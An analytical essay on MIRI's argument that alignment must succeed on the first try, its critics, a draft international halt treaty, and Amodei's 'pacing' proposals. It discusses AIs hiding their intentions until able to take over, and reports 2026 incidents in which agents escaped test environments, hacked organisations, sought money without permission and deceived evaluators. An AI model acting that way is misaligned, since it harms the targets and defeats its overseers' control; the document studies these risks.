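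Gradual deployment is supposed to make the final step small. In a 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199 and use it to help. Each generation would oversee the training of the next. If each generation has probability *p* of successfully aligning the next, the chance that *n* steps in a row succeed is *pⁿ*. Over twenty steps, that chance is about 67% if *p* is 98%, and 12% if *p* is 90%.

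That calculation is too pessimistic if developers can notice a failed handover and try again. Only the generations that are too powerful to switch off or retrain have to work the first time. If there are three of those, and each has a 90% chance of working, the overall chance is 73%, which would meet Yudkowsky's low bar.

Yudkowsky's side doubts both the small steps and the overseers. Some abilities appear all at once. A network that has memorised a times table may suddenly learn how multiplication works and then handle numbers far beyond the table. The researcher who proposed gradual deployment argued that an overseer has the easier job, since checking a proof is easier than finding one. Yudkowsky replied that this fails if the checker has flaws, because a powerful enough search will find answers that exploit them.

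In the most optimistic version of the argument, failures will grow gradually and give plenty of warning. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an alignment researcher complains that Yudkowsky and Soares see everything in binary terms in their 2025 book. The reviewer expects AI to pass from human to superhuman level at different times in different skills, with many accidents along the way. For the warnings to fail, early models that are still bad at many things would have to be perfect at hiding their intentions, and care so much about a future takeover that they left it to a later generation of AI. The reviewer admits that people might explain away the failures, but then humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all".

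The book's companion material, quoted in a comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, answers with an imaginary co-worker named Bob. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, and you test him by making him mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, so the test doesn't show what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that can't take over has a reason to behave that disappears once it can. Researchers could try to simulate the opportunity, but they would need a theory of how the AI's mind works and how it changes as it grows, and they couldn't fully test that theory in advance.

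The reviewer replies that there would be many Bobs, and some would run a town and then a province before anyone let one run the country. That improves the test a good deal, since a mayor has real power to abuse. It works less well if the Bobs learn to hide their intentions. A commenter describes a case in which AIs can reliably do this above some level of ability X, but can take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study only AIs below X, which can't reliably hide their intentions, and would have to hope that what they learned still applied at Y.

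The size of the gap between when AIs become good at deception and when they become capable of takeover matters more than whether progress is smooth. People will get plenty of warning if AIs become capable of takeover first. If AIs learn to deceive first, the warnings will stop even if progress is perfectly smooth. Nobody knows which ability will come first.

### The agents that got out

In the summer of 2026, both sides got some real failures to argue about. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its incidents at the end of July, a week after OpenAI disclosed similar ones. Platformer reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI then let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, examine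 the incident. They spent six days on it and published a 91-page report.

AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that Anthropic's incidents began as early as April, in environments that were supposed to be sealed off. One model tried to access money without permission. The damage appears to have been limited. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents running on OpenAI's models, like Claude, had taken unauthorised actions online in British tests that year.

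Critics of the single-try argument can fairly say they predicted this. The failures were serious, people survived them, and outsiders got to study one in detail. Theo Bearman, a researcher quoted by Common Dreams, called the OpenAI incident a "quintessential warning shot".

MIRI can read the same events as confirmation of its view. Two leading AI companies wrongly thought they had contained their models, and at least three months passed between the first of Anthropic's incidents and the public disclosure. With an AI able to do far more damage, that delay could have been much too long. The escapes also happened while the problem was still relatively easy, since these models couldn't have taken over even if they had tried.

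The incidents support the critics more strongly on one narrow point, that some dangerous behaviour clearly shows itself before it is fatal. They are weaker evidence about what AIs want, because at least the OpenAI agents were taking part in a hacking exercise and may have carried on with the assigned task in the wrong place. The argument about learning from failure also depends on companies fixing the underlying problem rather than only the particular hole the agents used, and the incidents can't show whether they will.

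### What would count against the theory

Barnett and colleagues' deeper objection is that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. If a model behaves badly, the two present it as evidence of alien drives. If it behaves well, they say that its makers trained it to seem friendly, so we can learn little from its friendliness. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. It's possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They accept that Yudkowsky and Soares can't be expected to produce a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want a theory about training methods to make some prediction about the systems people are training today.

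They also argue that the ordinary way of making technology safe has been working. They say OpenAI's models became much better at following instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5 without a grand solution to alignment, because the company released models, saw what went wrong and patched it.

The cookie comparison leaves out that we trust co-workers partly because they are human and we know a great deal about what humans want. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a new sort of mind. And if people who expect doom and people who expect safety both predict friendly behaviour until an AI is strong enough to take over, then friendly behaviour can't confirm either view. People who share Yudkowsky's fears often make this point, and say that their opponents' predictions are just as hard to falsify as their own.

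That's true, but it only makes their case as strong as the opposing one. That may be enough to justify caution, but it can't support near-certainty that everyone will die.

Yudkowsky has made some predictions that people could check. In the 2021 discussion he said he expected AGI to look less like GPT-3, a language model, and more like MuZero, a game-playing program that plays better when it has more computing power to plan its moves. That was roughly half right. Today's leading systems descend from models like GPT-3, but companies now train them heavily by reinforcement learning, as DeepMind trained MuZero, and they do better on hard problems when they have more computing power to reason with. However, his prediction was about how AI would become capable, and Barnett and colleagues are asking for one about what goals training gives an AI.

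The reviewer of the 2025 book also asked what evidence from current AIs would change the pessimists' expectations. One commenter wrote that either of two results would change them substantially, but probably not the overall view. Developers could get today's models to almost never fail safety tests and to stop deleting customers' code, or they could fully explain how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works.

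## Why MIRI now asks for an international halt

In 2017 MIRI began a new, engineering-heavy attempt to solve alignment. In December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

MIRI didn't turn to governments earlier because, until about 2023, it thought a treaty was even less likely than a technical breakthrough. It then lost more hope in research. It also came to think a treaty was more likely, because people outside the field took the danger more seriously than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME was the magazine's most-visited page for a week, and majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday.

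The case for a halt therefore depends on how it compares with other plans. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. Someone who gives alignment research a one-in-three chance of success can agree with MIRI about treaties and still reject its ranking of policy work above research.

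### From an off switch to a shutdown

MIRI set three objectives in its January update. It wanted major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it out of careless or malicious hands. It wanted to explain the danger to a wide audience, mainly to make such an agreement possible. It also planned to continue its research, probably at a lower priority.

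If a halt couldn't be agreed, MIRI's second choice was an "off switch": the laws, controls on computing power and working procedures that would let governments stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, at short notice. MIRI thought there might be little time to build one. In autumn 2023 it polled most of its researchers, and their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. This person wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and expected persuading the AI companies to achieve more in the next few years than legislation would.

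MIRI doesn't want a permanent ban, and says that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. But it concedes that regulators may struggle to tell when it has become safe to resume. Soares suggested getting around this by making people smarter, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and leaving alignment to them. He and Yudkowsky both think humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. A regulator could probably check whether a person had become smarter more easily than whether a superintelligence was safe. But nobody knows how to make people smarter in this way, just as nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.

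By May, MIRI had taken a firmer position. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent disaster. It refused to seek a compromise because it expected the usual political process to weaken a bill until it had no effect. It argued that policymakers would pass strong enough laws if and only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

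Governments probably don't need to agree that AI would end the human race before they halt it. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 without first agreeing that the tests would do so. MIRI's own governance researchers have since pointed out that people might back a halt because they fear war or mass unemployment.

### Why one careful project would still fail

The halt MIRI asks for is more than a very large alignment tax imposed on everyone at once so that nobody falls behind. If that were its only purpose, it would be enough to ban every project except one, run that one internationally, and let it take as long as it needs. MIRI (2025) considered this arrangement in a September blog post and concluded that by far the most likely result is that everyone dies.

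A project can use extra time to align an AGI only if it knows what work to do. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an international AI project to an international team of alchemists, who can't turn lead into gold any better than a lone alchemist can.

The comparison with alchemy supports a weaker conclusion than they want. Given a few centuries and no rivals, alchemists became chemists, and physicists at CERN have since turned lead into gold, though in amounts too small to see. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible too, so a single project with unlimited time should eventually achieve it.

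They also argue that its directors wouldn't have unlimited patience. The directors would have to refuse thousands of proposals for more powerful systems, probably for decades, while researchers promised them a cure for cancer. As precedents, the supplement cites Chernobyl, where operators had tried the fatal safety test three times in earlier years, and *Challenger*, whose last launch NASA had put off three times. The authors suggest that three delays seem to be about as many as people can tolerate.

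Two disasters can't establish that limit, because a fourth postponement that ends safely doesn't lead to an inquiry report. Two weeks before *Challenger*, another shuttle flew safely after NASA had postponed it more than three times. The worry about directors is still reasonable, whatever the exact number, because the directors of an institute that exists to build superintelligence will find it hard to keep deciding not to build it.

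### What the agreement would ban

MIRI's governance researchers have drafted the treaty they would like to see. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Both countries would sit on an executive council, and each would independently check the other's compliance. The researchers think a halt by one country would achieve little. An American pause might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might last a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere.

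The main limit is on training, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²², anyone may train freely.

The upper limit is low enough that nobody could train another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that, by the draft's figures, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

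To enforce this, governments would find the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory and gather them all into monitored sites. Outside those sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training, so a hidden cluster of 16 would need about two years to reach the upper limit.

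That holds only while training methods stay the same, which is why the draft also bans research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. After *n* years, a training run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 3ⁿ × 10²² operations today, and 3ⁿ reaches 100 in a little over four years. By then anyone could legally build, without asking, a model that today would require the largest run the agreement allows. A single invention can also take years off that time. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.

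The ban would cover research that makes general AI more capable or cheating harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. They propose monitoring these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

If a country defied the agreement, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means "to disrupt, slow, or impede" its project. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) had been blunter about such means, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

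Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone trains an AI that can do much of AI research by itself, and their draft treaty assumes that it will. That assumption has become less plausible in the past year. After that point, limits on training wouldn't be enough, and governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which is far more intrusive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its own successors. If he is right, a treaty signed in 2027 would already need controls that this draft leaves out.

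### How long it would last

Scher and colleagues say the halt could last decades. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't know whether it would be enough, and they think ending a long halt early would be easier than extending a short one.

This is sensible if the treaty holds. A treaty with a 3% chance of collapsing each year has an 86% chance of lasting five years and only a 54% chance of lasting twenty. The authors acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

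They leave the conditions for ending the halt open to debate, but suggest several. One is an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems. Another is a consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence. A third is a single, globally monitored project that proceeds cautiously. MIRI had said two months earlier that a similar project would kill everyone, but this one would start after somebody had found the alignment method.

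Requiring a track record before lifting the halt is harder to reconcile with MIRI's other views. During a halt, researchers could build that record only on weak systems, and Yudkowsky has long argued that success with weak systems doesn't show what will happen on the first critical try. Taken strictly, his argument means that no track record could ever justify lifting the halt. Soares's proposal to wait for smarter people at least avoids this problem.

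Many AI companies hope for a much shorter wait because they expect AI to do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that the first AGIs may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would be dangerous to rely on. The first objection weakens as AI gets better at research, but the second remains because people would still need some way to tell a sound solution from one that only looks sound.

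### Whether the halt would be worth it

Scher and colleagues partly agree with the many people who think a halt is impossible. They write that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign one, and propose starting with transparency measures and building from there. Events since then have helped their case a little. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though that is a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Amodei himself also wants the two countries to coordinate on safety.

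Amodei also objects that a halt could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. This is a serious objection to one country halting alone, but MIRI proposes an international halt. Against that proposal, the strength of the objection depends on whether anyone can align a superintelligence. If someone can, it matters enormously who does so first, because a country that broke the agreement could take over the world. MIRI expects that a superintelligence built by such a country would kill everyone, including its builders.

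Other critics fear that the agreement would lead to authoritarianism at home, since it would have governments track chips and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That risk should trouble anyone who expects alignment to succeed, but MIRI expects it to fail, so this is an odd argument for MIRI to rely on.

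A halt may mean losing very large benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify stopping.

Whether a 10% risk of extinction justifies a halt depends on how long the halt lasts. About 60 million people die each year. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, or about 13 years of deaths at the current rate. So even if superintelligence would abolish death the day it arrived, a halt of less than 13 years that removed a 10% risk would prevent more expected deaths among people alive today than it caused. At a risk of 50%, the limit rises to about 67 years. Justifying a halt of several decades therefore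 requires a risk higher than 10%, benefits that fall short of abolishing death, or some weight for people not yet born. MIRI's position is consistent, because MIRI puts the risk far above 10% and cares a great deal about future generations.

Some critics of MIRI's change of course predicted that it would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research. The direct loss to research is small, since MIRI expected to spend only about $5.6 million in all of 2024. The discouragement could matter more, because MIRI did much to found the field and was now telling newcomers, in a December update, that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" (MIRI 2024). Nobody seems to have measured how many people this put off. A successful halt would easily make up for the lost research by giving researchers decades to work, but the loss would remain if no halt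 came.

### Two weeks or many years

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, argued publicly for slowing down because AI was playing a growing part in building new AI and OpenAI's agents had escaped that summer. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying a model to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Researchers can learn far more from today's models, he wrote, and even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes China.

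In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei distinguishes pacing from a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He asks for a law that would make companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. For now, Anthropic will try a shorter wait and not use a new frontier model for such research during "the first 14 days after training", as quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect caution on this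 scale to cost much.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only safe thing is to stop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that Anthropic should have a say in how fast frontier AI develops, because it was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

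The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has tried to work out what the waits would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays, with wide uncertainty:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
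| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. By the same modelling, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Lifland welcomes the waits but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would accept either MIRI's draft agreement or his own group's plan, which, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, would delay superintelligence to 2040. Unlike MIRI, he also has a plan in case this fails. If China seems determined to race whatever happens, he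 thinks America should resume research as slowly as it can without losing.

Amodei thinks careful work can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Measuring the extra time in months makes sense under that theory, but not if researchers still lack the methods.

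MIRI has shown no sign of softening its position. Its website now says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". Soares (2026) stands by the book's central claim in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. In October, Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. MIRI's effort to sway public opinion has gone better than its research did. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that a congressman held up the book in the chambers of Congress, and that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon.

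Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, which is close to the two-year minimum that Yudkowsky thought in 2017 a careful project would need. On Lifland's figures, the 60-to-90-day wait would supply no more than five months of that time. The rest would have to come from Amodei's broader proposal that governments block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities, which would require someone to know how to tell whether a model's safety has kept up.
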